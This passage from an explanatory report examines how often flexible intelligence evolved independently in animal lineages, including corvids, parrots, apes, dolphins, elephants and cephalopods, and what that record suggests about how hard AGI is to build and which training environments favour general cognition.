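# What convergent animal intelligence reveals about environments that select for general cognition

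## Why look to animals to judge how hard general intelligence is to produce?

Some animals, notably octopuses and crows, can solve problems that neither instinct nor past experience has prepared them for. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, describe how Betty, a captive crow, bent a straight wire into a hook without prior training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The roboticist Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster inside a corked fishbowl. It probes the bowl, retreats to its lair, and comes back several times before wrapping three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulling. These are anecdotes about single animals, but experiments suggest similar abilities. *Time in mind* (2026), a review of research on memory and the sense of time,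 credits the crow family with flexible planning, and cuttlefish, close relatives of the octopus, with remembering the circumstances in which they learned something.

The last common ancestor of two lineages is the most recent species from which both descend. According to the same review, the crow's lineage split from that of mammals about 320 million years ago, and the octopus's from that of all vertebrates more than 550 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe the older of these two ancestors, shared by humans, crows and octopuses, as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. An octopus today has around 500 million neurons, about ten thousand times as many as most other molluscs, according to the review *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025). Most of what makes up the octopus's brain and ours must therefore have evolved after the two lineages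 split.

Biologists still disagree about when the wormlike ancestor lived. They date it with molecular clocks, which convert genetic differences between living species into time, and the result depends heavily on the fossil deposits used to calibrate the clock. Carlisle and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, dated it to between 569 and 582 million years ago. Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, rejected some of the deposits behind that figure and obtained central estimates between 667 and 705 million years ago. Either date leaves more than half a billion years of separate evolution, so the disagreement matters little for the study of intelligence.

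What the common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates already had matters more. Jokura and Jékely (2026) review the dispute in *Revisiting nerve nets*. Some biologists think the ancestor had a centralised nervous system, because the genes that specify types of nerve cell are active in much the same order across the body of a marine worm as in vertebrates. Others think it had only a nerve net, a loose mesh of neurons without a brain, and that later lineages condensed the mesh into cords and brains by reusing the same inherited genes. Jokura and Jékely suspect that centralisation is older than many of their colleagues suppose. If they are right, octopuses and vertebrates both inherited the beginnings of a brain, and less of their similarity evolved independently. On either view, the ancestor had nothing close to the abilities of an octopus.

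### Descent and convergence

Two species can share a trait because both inherited it from a common ancestor or because their lineages evolved it separately. Biologists call the second case convergent evolution.

Humans and crows both have a camera eye, in which a lens focuses an image onto a retina, because they inherited it from an early vertebrate. Octopuses evolved their camera eye independently, and its wiring is different. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which causes a blind spot. In the octopus, as Moravec notes, the optic nerve joins the retina from behind, so there is no blind spot. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that eyes in every lineage rely on opsins, a family of light-sensitive proteins, and on some of the same regulatory genes, and that the common ancestor already had both. An organ can therefore evolve independently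 in separate lineages from parts that they all inherited. The same caution applies to brains, since neurons are older than the split between octopuses and vertebrates.

Convergence often has a common cause. One candidate is a selection pressure, a feature of the physical or social surroundings that helps individuals with some inherited traits leave more offspring than others. Where food is hard to reach, for instance, individuals that can work out how to get it may raise more young. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, name another candidate, a mathematical constraint that leaves few workable designs for any system that has to process information. If selection pressures explain why clever animals resemble one another, the animal record is mostly informative about habitats, but if constraints explain it, the record is also informative about the problem of intelligence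 in any system.

The trait that is supposed to have converged also needs a definition. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) adopts a broad definition of cognition as the mental processes behind perception, learning, decision-making and memory. General cognition is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated situations, including new ones. Flexible intelligence is the partial form of it that researchers credit to some animals, and includes abilities such as innovation, planning and learning new rules. Not everyone accepts that such abilities can be compared across species. According to *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (Barton and Barrett, 2025), many psychologists treat intelligence as a general solution that distant lineages reached separately, just as they separately evolved wings. Barton and Barrett object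 that an animal's thinking is inseparable from its particular body and senses, and that the abilities psychologists list come from the study of humans. If they are right, a count of how often intelligence evolved may group together abilities that are not alike.

### The evolutionary argument for AI

Moravec used the variety of clever animals to argue that engineers could build intelligence. His essay surveys octopuses and squid, crows and ravens, whales, elephants and apes, and concludes that intelligence evolved independently in molluscs and vertebrates and is easier to construct than people sometimes assume. The argument relies on the principle that if something has evolved naturally, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. Moravec compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved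 it with engines that had enough power for their weight. He thought that AI in the 1970s similarly lacked computing power, estimating that computers were about a million times too slow to match a human nervous system, and he believed that engineers could close the gap in ten years.

Moravec overrated some animals (he thought dolphins as good as humans at many kinds of problem solving), and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, criticized a draft of his argument in May 1976. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) doubted that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also rejected the suggestion that engineers should use neural nets because animals do, since "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution." This second objection does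 not undermine Moravec's main point, because an evolved brain proves that intelligence is possible, whatever other designs might also work. It is much weaker evidence about which method engineers should choose.

The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the argument a compact form that does not mention animals. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) starts from the premise that evolution produced human-level intelligence. His second premise is that if evolution could do so, humans can produce AI before long. He concludes that, absent defeaters, they will. By AI he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he means within centuries. Defeaters include disasters and a decision not to proceed. The support for the second premise is that evolution works without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce human-level intelligence much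 faster.

Chalmers anticipated the objection that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, to produce intelligence. He therefore reworded both premises to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". A critic who believes extraordinary luck was involved must now deny that evolution produced intelligence in this way, rather than deny that humans could produce it too. The rewording makes the argument's structure clearer but doesn't resolve the doubt about luck.

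Shulman and Bostrom split the inference into smaller steps:

- Evolution produced human intelligence.
- If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.
- If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom stress that the step from evolution to engineers needs its own support, because it assumes some confidence in human ingenuity. They also consider a version that doesn't depend on ingenuity, in which engineers rerun evolution on computers. They roughly estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, against 10^16 for the fastest supercomputer of the time. Even a century of steady improvement in hardware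 would not close that gap. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by leaving out the parts of evolution unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A literal rerun therefore offers little support, and the argument has to rely on the more general idea that a problem blind selection solved cannot be very hard.

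The argument then rests on the premise that human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. If that is true, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent inhabitants. At the other extreme, workable designs are so rare that, in Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, only one planet with life in 10^1000 produces them. We cannot tell from our own existence which is the case, because any species able to ask the question will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, however rarely that happens elsewhere. This observation selection effect does not guarantee that the species will also find clever octopuses and crows, so abilities that evolved several times are better evidence that evolution can produce them without extraordinary luck.

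### Habitats and training environments

Engineers today mostly produce AI by training, which Chalmers listed as a separate route from simulated evolution. He described training as requiring an initial system, a learning algorithm, and exposure to the right sort of environment. An AI system's training environment is the data, tasks and feedback from which it learns. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Animals may offer some evidence about which training environments would be right for AGI, because habitats have been shaping brains for hundreds of millions of years.

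Evolution and AI training have a similar structure. In a habitat, animals differ in their genes, the genes affect how their brains grow and learn, and the animals whose behaviour suits the habitat leave more offspring. Over many generations, the genes behind that behaviour become common. In training, a program gives a model data or tasks, scores its output, and adjusts the numbers inside the model so that it will score better next time. Both processes favour whatever works on the problems at hand, without aiming at general cognition. If a few fixed habits are enough to deal with those problems, the process may produce nothing more. Biology might give some idea of which environments require more than fixed habits.

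Some evidence suggests that habitats and training can lead to the same solutions. Solé and Seoane describe artificial networks trained to recognise objects, in which individual units respond much as neurons in the human visual system do during the same task. This may be because both had to cope with the same regularities in natural images, where edges are the simplest and most salient features. The similarity supports the comparison between habitats and training for vision, but it does not show that planning or reasoning would converge in the same way.

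The main weakness of the comparison is that selection acts on genes over generations, while training adjusts one model directly. Selection can favour genes that build crows which learn well, but what a crow learns does not enter its genes, so each crow has to start learning from scratch. Training changes the same model that is later used, so it resembles a lifetime of learning at least as much as it resembles evolution. It also begins from a design that engineers have already chosen.

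Moravec (1998) remarked that animals learn individually, whereas a company can train a program once, over months or years, and give every customer a copy that is "born" fully educated. For an animal, the benefits of learning have to outweigh the drawbacks within a single lifetime, and Shulman and Bostrom note that in very deadly surroundings that lifetime may be too short. A model doesn't have this limit. Engineers can also arrange problems so that they get harder gradually, which would happen in a habitat only by chance. For these reasons, a setting that would never have produced a clever animal might still produce a capable model.

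The opposite error is also possible. A genome has little room for ready-made answers, so a varied habitat may favour brains that can learn. A large model trained on equally varied problems might instead store many answers and score well without becoming much more general. The animal record is therefore probably a better guide to which kinds of problem call for general cognition than to how quickly, or with how little compute, a particular course of training would produce it.

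How much we can learn about AI from octopuses and crows depends on three questions. The first is whether their habitats selected for general cognition or a collection of separate skills, and why only one lineage went on to reach human-level intelligence. The second is how far we can trust the evolutionary record, given that we are one of its outcomes. The third is whether this evidence implies that many training environments would lead to AGI, or only rare ones.

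## Which lineages evolved flexible intelligence independently?

To conclude that a lineage evolved flexible intelligence independently, biologists need evidence that its members can solve problems flexibly, and reason to think that the ancestor it shares with other intelligent lineages could not. Behaviour leaves few fossils, so most of this evidence comes from testing living animals and comparing their brains. The evidence is much stronger for some lineages than for others.

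### Apes, ravens and parrots

Great apes are our closest relatives. *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) dates their splits from the human line to between 12 and 6 million years ago. The broadest comparison of apes with humans uses the Primate Cognition Test Battery. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) recounts the battery's history. Its physical tasks include finding hidden food, comparing quantities and picking a tool that works, and its social tasks include following a person's gaze and copying a solution. Children aged two and a half and chimpanzees aged about ten did similarly well on the physical tasks, but the children did much better on the social ones.

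Long-tailed macaques and olive baboons later performed largely comparably to apes on the same test battery. The skills it measures may therefore be older than the apes, and humans and apes probably inherited them from a common ancestor. Humans and apes therefore count as a single primate lineage when counting independent origins.

Birds are far more distant, with estimates for their last common ancestor with mammals ranging from 296 to 324 million years ago. Pika and colleagues adapted the battery for eight hand-raised common ravens from four pairs of siblings, which answered by pointing with their beaks or pecking. The birds faced nine physical and six social tasks at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months of age. In one task, an experimenter put food under one of three cups, switched the cups around and let the raven choose. In another, one piece of food lay on a strip of cloth and a second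 lay beside an identical strip, so the raven could pull in only the first piece. One raven dropped out in the second round, leaving seven.

Pika and colleagues compared the ravens' scores with those of chimpanzees and orangutans on the original battery. The ravens matched the apes in comparing quantities and in tasks about what a person was looking at or trying to do. They scored slightly lower on causal reasoning and some communication tasks, and clearly lower on tracking where food had moved. That weakness is surprising in a bird that hides food and raids the stores of others. Pika and colleagues suspect the ravens treated the experimenter as a rival for the food. Scores barely changed with age, so the birds already had these skills at four months.

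The word "parallel" in the paper's title is fair for most of the tasks. But seven or eight birds from four families are too few to establish that ravens and apes are equal, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference. The test of whether the gap between species depended on the type of task gave a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, although the paper reports it as significant. The two experimenters had also raised the birds, which probably helped them do well. Some tasks also test only a first step towards the skill they are named after. For example, a raven can follow a person's gaze without understanding what the person is thinking.

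Familiarity with the testers may also explain a puzzling result with parrots. When Krasheninnikova and colleagues gave the battery to four parrot species, the birds performed at chance on every scale. Their testers had not raised them, and some were strangers.

Parrots do well on tests of object permanence, which is knowing that things still exist when out of sight. The 2026 review of corvids (the crow family, which includes ravens) by Miller and colleagues describes a standard series of these tests, originally designed for infants. In the hardest stage, the experimenter hides an object under a small cup, moves the cup behind a screen and leaves the object there without the animal seeing. The animal has to work out where the object is, for example by checking the cup and then searching behind the screen. Great apes, parrots and corvids have all reached this stage. The parrots' poor scores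 on the battery are therefore weak evidence that they lack the skills it measures.

### Bird brains and mammal brains

Corvids and parrots show flexible intelligence with brains of 1 to 25 grams, compared with about 400 grams for a chimpanzee, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*. For the first half of the twentieth century, anatomists assumed that birds could not be very clever because they lack a neocortex, the six-layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. But birds and mammals both have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. Most of it becomes the layered cortex in mammals, while its neurons gather in clusters in birds. *NSF Workshop Report* also describes some layers and columns in the sensory areas of the bird pallium.

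Parrots and songbirds, which include corvids, have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, according to *Bird brains*. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* adds that corvids and parrots have as many forebrain neurons as some primates with much larger brains, or more. In *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022) compiled counts for 251 species of birds, mammals and reptiles and found that birds and mammals have about 20 times as many neurons as expected for a reptile of the same body size. A goldcrest, a 4.5-gram bird, has 164 million neurons, about twice as many as a 90-kilogram Nile crocodile, while a human has about 86 billion.

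Neuron counts are only a rough guide to intelligence. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that bird species with more neurons in the pallium innovate more. But larger animals also have more neurons. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* calculates that body size accounts for about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals, and about 90% among primates.

Similar abilities and dense neurons do not show whether birds and mammals evolved their brain circuits separately. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes the dispute. In the 1960s, the anatomist Harvey Karten traced the connections in bird brains and found circuits much like those of the mammalian neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from their common ancestor. A few decades later, Luis Puelles compared embryos and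 concluded that the circuits had evolved separately, because they grow from different parts of the pallium in the two groups.

Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two approaches. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, examined a circuit that chicks, geckos and mice all have. One group of neurons receives signals from the senses, a second combines them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. They injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that labels newly formed neurons. In a main part of the chick's pallium, the receiving neurons form first, whereas in mice other neurons of the cortex form before them. The chick and mouse circuits also grow from different regions of the embryonic pallium. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that birds and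 mammals evolved similar circuits separately. In geckos, however, one circuit forms in the mammalian order and another in the order seen in chicks. The common ancestor may have had simple versions of both.

The other two studies compared individual cell types. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* found that birds share most of their inhibitory neurons, which damp down other neurons' activity, with mammals and reptiles. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, have diverged outside the hippocampus, a region important for memory. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each cell type. It also found that inhibitory neurons were closely similar, while excitatory neurons varied in how similar they were. Both studies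 found that neurons in one region of the bird pallium resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

Specialists still disagree about what these results show. According to Quanta Magazine, Maria Tosches thinks they show that Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün thinks they fit Karten's view better. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* traces the basic connections of the neocortex back to the earliest vertebrates, which would mean that birds and mammals both inherited much of this wiring. Most plausibly, the common ancestor had a pallium, many of the cell types and perhaps some basic wiring, and each lineage separately evolved complex circuits from these.

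### Dolphins and elephants

The common ancestor of primates and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) lived more than 95 million years ago (Marino, Connor and colleagues, 2007, *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition*). Cetaceans evolved from hoofed mammals about 55 million years ago, and fossil skulls show that the earliest ones did not have especially large brains for their bodies. Toothed whales, the group that includes dolphins, evolved large brains later, so they must have done so independently of apes. Their cortex is also unusual because it is thin, more folded than a human's, and missing the fourth layer, which receives signals from the senses in most land mammals.

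Some of the best behavioural evidence from dolphins comes from an experiment on imitation. Researchers in Honolulu placed two bottlenose dolphins side by side, separated by a partition so that they could see each other but not each other's trainer. One trainer signalled to the first dolphin to perform a behaviour, or to choose one itself. The other trainer then told the second dolphin either to copy the behaviour or to do something else. Both dolphins copied familiar and new behaviours on request. They also copied people at the poolside or on a television screen, using the tail in place of a leg. Automatic mimicry cannot explain these results, because the dolphins also did something else when told to.

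Two trained dolphins are a very small sample, and Marino and colleagues were writing to rebut a sceptic, Paul Manger. He had argued that cetacean brains grew large to keep warm and that no behavioural evidence showed complex cognition in cetaceans. The imitation experiment is hard to reconcile with his second claim, whatever made the brains grow.

Marino and colleagues cite a mirror test as evidence for elephants. Typically, an experimenter marks a part of the animal's body that it can see only in a mirror, then watches whether it uses the mirror to inspect the mark. Apes, two dolphins and elephants have passed. Passing shows that an animal can connect a reflection with its own body, but this is a single skill, and the ravens' results cover many more skills.

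The elephant's line split from ours roughly 100 million years ago. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014) propose that the brains of early mammals followed the same pattern as those of the elephant's wider group, in which neurons became sparser as brains got larger. Primates pack more neurons into a brain of a given size. Elephants and apes therefore seem to have evolved large brains in different ways, which supports counting them as separate cases.

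### Cuttlefish, octopuses and bees

Cephalopods are the molluscs that include octopuses, cuttlefish and squid. Their last common ancestor with humans was a wormlike animal that lived more than 550 million years ago. Their central brain is a set of lobes around the gullet, but most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms.

In *Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item*, Billard, Clayton and Jozet-Alves (2020) tested source memory, the ability to remember how one learned something. They showed a cuttlefish a live crab in a glass tube, poured water that smelled of crab into its tank, or did neither. To get food, the animal then had to approach a panel with a cross if it had seen the crab, one with an arrow if it had smelled it, and a blank one if it had done neither. Nine cuttlefish learned these rules in 56 trials on average.

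The researchers then added a delay between the crab and the panels, and offered only the cross and the arrow. After one hour, all nine cuttlefish chose correctly, and after three hours, eight did. With a shrimp in place of the crab, only five chose correctly after one hour and three after three hours, which is no better than guessing. They had probably learned how to respond to the sight and smell of a crab, rather than a general rule about seeing and smelling.

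In a second experiment, Billard and colleagues trained six cuttlefish, five of them from the first experiment, on crabs, shrimp and fish. One began to swim abnormally and did not take the final test. The other five all chose correctly with an item that was new to them, even after three hours. If they were guessing, all five would be right about once in 32 attempts. More varied training probably taught them the general rule, although they were also older and most had practised for longer. The animals may also have responded to whichever sense the item had last stimulated, without recalling the event. To rule this out, Billard and colleagues propose presenting two items in different contexts, one by sight and one by smell, and testing the animal on one of them.

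*False memories in cuttlefish* reports that cuttlefish chose wrongly 20% of the time without misleading information and 50% of the time after misleading visual cues. Later experience can apparently distort a cuttlefish's memory, as it can a person's. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* describes a cuttlefish maze, modelled on work with octopuses, in which patterned fabric marked the exit. Once the cuttlefish had learned the exit, the experimenters moved the fabric. By the sixth move, two animals adapted almost perfectly. The better-known feats of octopuses, such as unscrewing jar lids and escaping from aquarium tanks, are weaker evidence because observers often don't know how much trial and error came before.

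Cephalopods also have unusual genetics, which O'Brien, Roumbedakis and Winkelmann (2018) review in *The Current State of Cephalopod Science*. Octopuses have a greatly enlarged family of genes important for neuron development, an expansion that biologists had previously seen only in vertebrates. Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish also edit the RNA copies of more than half of their active genes, often changing the resulting proteins. Their distant relative the nautilus does not, so this extensive editing probably evolved after the two groups split. Because octopuses and cuttlefish share it, they are best treated as one origin of flexible intelligence.

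Bees descend from the same wormlike ancestor. A honeybee's brain has only about a million neurons, but bees can learn to tell colours and odours apart. Since this kind of learning does not require a large brain, evidence of flexible intelligence has to come from more demanding tasks.

### Counting the origins

| Lineage | Last common ancestor with humans | Brain plan | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
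| Great apes | 6–12 million years ago | Six-layered cortex with densely packed neurons | Chimpanzees match young children on physical tasks |
| Corvids | About 300–320 million years ago | Clustered pallium with densely packed neurons | Ravens come close to apes on most of a 15-task battery |
| Parrots | About 300–320 million years ago | Clustered pallium with densely packed neurons | They infer where a hidden object has gone |
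| Dolphins | More than 95 million years ago | Thin, highly folded cortex without a fourth layer | Two dolphins copied new behaviours on request |
| Elephants | Roughly 100 million years ago | Large layered cortex with sparser neurons | They recognise themselves in a mirror |
| Cephalopods | More than 550 million years ago | Lobed brain; in octopuses, most neurons are in the arms | Cuttlefish remember whether they saw or smelt an item |
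| Bees | More than 550 million years ago | Very small brain with about a million neurons | They learn to tell colours and odours apart |

If every lineage in the table except bees has flexible intelligence, it evolved up to six times. But the six are not equally independent. Corvids and parrots split about 96 million years ago, and their common ancestor already had an unusually neuron-rich brain. Kverková and colleagues found only four major increases in neuron numbers, relative to body size, in more than 300 million years. These came with the first birds, the first mammals, the primates, and a large group of land birds that includes crows, parrots, hawks and owls. (Their method highlights increases only in groups with more than three species in the sample, so it could not have singled out elephants, of which only three species survive.)

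Parrots and corvids then evolved partly separately. Parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every neuron in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, compared with 0.98 in songbirds and 0.7 in other birds, according to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*. It seems reasonable to treat parrots and corvids as two late advances from a shared starting point.

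A stricter method counts only the times complex circuits evolved from an ancestor without them. Mammals count once because apes, dolphins and elephants all inherited a neocortex, and birds count once for a similar reason. Cephalopods bring the total to three. If early vertebrates already had the essential wiring, birds and mammals count as one, and the total is two. Three fits the 2025 studies better, because they found that birds and mammals build their circuits differently.

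The count also depends on how much an animal has to do to qualify. If it had to do well on a test battery as broad as the ravens', only primates and corvids would clearly qualify. If learning to tell colours apart were enough, bees, pigs and horses would qualify too, but the number of independent origins might fall, because so many distant relatives have this ability that they may have inherited it from an early common ancestor. Neurons count as a single origin, since all of these lineages inherited them.

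## Is what evolved repeatedly general cognition or a set of specialised skills?

Counting origins assumes that crows, apes and cuttlefish evolved versions of the same ability, but they may have evolved separate skills that each solve one kind of problem. Such skills can look clever, as when a digging wasp measures a hole before placing a larva and its prey inside. But if the wasp is interrupted partway through, it has to start the whole sequence again. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) give this example in *The evolution of general intelligence* and suggest that early vertebrates had only a collection of specialised skills. Evidence for general cognition has to rule out the possibility that this is still true of living animals.

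Three kinds of evidence could help distinguish general cognition from a set of specialised skills. One is success at tasks unlike any the animals' ancestors faced. Another is applying a solution from one domain, such as navigation, to another, such as dealing with rivals. The third is a tendency for individuals that do well on one test to do well on unrelated ones.

There is some evidence that birds can solve unfamiliar problems. In *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, Bastos and Taylor (2020) report that bird species that do not normally use tools have solved tool problems. They also describe experiments in which kea, a New Zealand parrot, chose between hidden samples that people had drawn from two jars of rewarding and unrewarding tokens. When a barrier inside each jar put some tokens out of reach, the kea took the barrier into account. The birds also preferred samples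 from a person who had earlier picked out rewarding tokens from a jar where these were rare. The kea could therefore combine a judgement about proportions with physical or social information.

The kea did not have to apply a solution learned in one domain to another, so this is not quite transfer. Burkart and colleagues found that nobody had tested whether rodents or primates with high overall scores are better at transfer, so most of the case for generality rests on correlated scores.

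### How a g factor arises

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with the g factor, a single number per person that accounts for as much of the difference in scores as possible. The same method works for animals. Here are invented scores for eight crows on three tests: learning a maze, reaching food around a transparent barrier, and tracking food hidden under moving cups.

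| Crow | Maze | Barrier | Cups | Average | Skills the crow has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | Memory, restraint, keen sight |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 | Memory, restraint |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | Memory, keen sight |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 | Restraint, keen sight |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Memory |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | Restraint |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | Keen sight |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |

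A researcher who saw only the scores would first rescale them so that each test contributes one unit of variation, three in total. The researcher would then look for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, which is g. Each pair of tests correlates at 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Because these correlations are equal, the best weights are also equal, so the crows rank the same on g as on their average score. The g factor captures 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 of the three units, or 67% of the variation.

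Yet these crows have three separate skills and no general ability. A crow with one skill is no more likely to have another. The scores correlate because each test requires two of the three skills, so any two tests share one. The maze requires memory and restraint, the barrier requires restraint and sight, and the cups require memory and sight.

A g factor can arise in other ways too. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, points out that all the tests in a battery may depend on one mechanism, such as associative learning, in which an animal links a cue to an outcome. Burkart and colleagues describe a model in which mental processes start out independent and strengthen one another as the individual develops. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* stresses that g describes differences within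 a group, so it does not measure how general any individual is. If all eight crows had every skill, they would all score 8 and there would be no g factor.

The percentage of variation that g explains is also easy to misread, because it depends on the number of tests as well as how strongly they correlate. If every pair of k tests correlates at r, the first factor explains (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variation. With five tests, it explains 40% when r is only 0.25, but with fifteen tests r must be about 0.36. Even five unrelated tests would give 20%. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, warn that incorrectly compressing many scores into a few factors can produce spurious results. In a case study, they kept the abilities separate and found genetic associations that compression would have hidden.

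### Correlated scores in mice, primates and birds

Burkart and colleagues' best evidence comes from mice, in which g generally explains 30% to 40% of the variation in test performance, compared with about 40% in humans. Mice with high g are also better at ignoring distractions, keeping several things in mind, and solving reasoning problems, such as working out by elimination what a new item means. Training mice's working memory raises their g.

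A mouse might also score well on every test because it is bold or energetic. Matzel and colleagues checked this by taking 21 other measurements of 43 mice, including running speed, balance and reactions to stress. General activity, fear and physical ability did not explain g, but mice with high g explored more. In a later experiment, anxiety-reducing drugs made mice explore more without improving their scores, so boldness alone is probably not the cause.

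The results for chimpanzees depend on the analysis. Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees on the Primate Cognition Test Battery. They sorted the tasks into domains in advance and found no g. They also found none in two-year-old children, although g is very well established in humans, so their analysis may have been unable to detect it. Hopkins and colleagues gave most of the same tasks to 99 chimpanzees without sorting them in advance, and did find a g factor. Genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in that factor.

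Comparisons between species also suggest some generality. Reader and colleagues collected reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extracting hidden food in 62 primate species. One factor explained 65% of the variation between species, and species with larger brains scored higher on it. If primates had evolved each skill separately, we would expect different species to excel at different things. But Burkart and colleagues note that including species as varied as lemurs and great apes raises the percentage. When Amici and colleagues analysed the scores of 99 individuals from seven primate species, they found no general factor.

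Burkart and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits a mix of general and specialised abilities better than specialised skills alone. This conclusion seems fair for mice and, less certainly, for primates. There is much less evidence for the other clever lineages. The studies of individual differences that they tabulate include bowerbirds and New Zealand robins, but no crows, parrots, dolphins, elephants or octopuses. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) have since added a study of pigeons, *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*.

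If the g factor in mice reflects general cognition, a modest form of general cognition does not require a large brain. Mammals may then have inherited this form from a common ancestor, and apes, dolphins and elephants would have separately evolved more of it. These three groups would still be evidence about which habitats favour general cognition, but not about how hard it is for general cognition to evolve in the first place.

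### Nutcrackers and pinyon jays

The crow family provides the best-known evidence for specialisation. Clark's nutcrackers depend heavily on food they have stored, while pinyon jays live in flocks of up to five hundred. Cauchoix and Chaine (2016), in *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, report that birds such as nutcrackers typically do better on spatial tasks than others in the family. Pinyon jays do better on tasks that resemble social challenges, including learning from others and transitive inference, which is working out that A outranks C from knowing that A outranks B and B outranks C. Each species is better at what its way of life demands, as we would expect if selection had improved particular skills.

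Some results do not fit this pattern. Bastos and Taylor report that pinyon jays also beat nutcrackers at reversal learning, in which the experimenter switches which of two options earns a reward. The jays did better whether the options differed in colour or in location. Nutcrackers therefore seem to be better at remembering places but not at every task that involves space, and the jays may have a flexibility that is useful beyond social life.

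A clearer case comes from *Heliconius* butterflies, which remember routes between distant flowers. They have greatly enlarged mushroom bodies, the parts of an insect's brain involved in learning and memory. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (Leadbeater and Thornton, 2025) reports that these butterflies have better long-term visual memory than their relatives but are no better at learning about smells. Selection can evidently enlarge a learning centre without improving learning in general.

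A specialised skill need not be innate. Burkart and colleagues point out that animals can acquire a skill through general learning and practise it until it becomes automatic. Chimpanzees from tool-using communities readily see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not. Differences between populations may therefore reflect what each had the chance to learn.

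A species can have both general abilities and a few outstanding skills, so the corvid results do not show that only specialised skills evolved. If only specialised skills did evolve, we can learn from animals which habitats improve memory for places or knowledge of companions, but very little about what produces general cognition.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s, the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that there was no good evidence for any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. He thought that they all learn by association, and that species score differently because of what he called contextual variables, such as eyesight, motivation and the design of the apparatus. These variables can affect scores a great deal. In one test, an animal uses a stick to get food out of a tube without letting the food fall into a trap. Apes did far better once experimenters let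 them pull the food towards them instead of pushing it away. The parrots' poor scores on the ape test battery may be another example.

Bastos and Taylor reply that contextual variables should be harder to control the more distantly two species are related. If Macphail were right, distant relatives should differ most in their scores. But great apes, corvids and parrots all pass the hardest test of object permanence, while closer relatives of each fail. Lemurs can find food they see being moved, so poor eyesight or lack of interest is unlikely to explain why they fail when the movement is hidden. Ring doves can also find hidden food but lose track of it when its container moves.

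This is a good argument against the claim that species never differ, though it still relies partly on failures, which are hard to interpret. It also concerns particular abilities rather than overall intelligence. For this reason, *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, another review of Macphail's claim, recommends comparing specific, measurable capacities.

If Macphail were right, crows and apes would have inherited their intelligence from an early vertebrate, and their habitats would have added nothing to it. All intelligent vertebrates would then count as a single case of intelligence evolving.

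### Can cognition be separated from the body?

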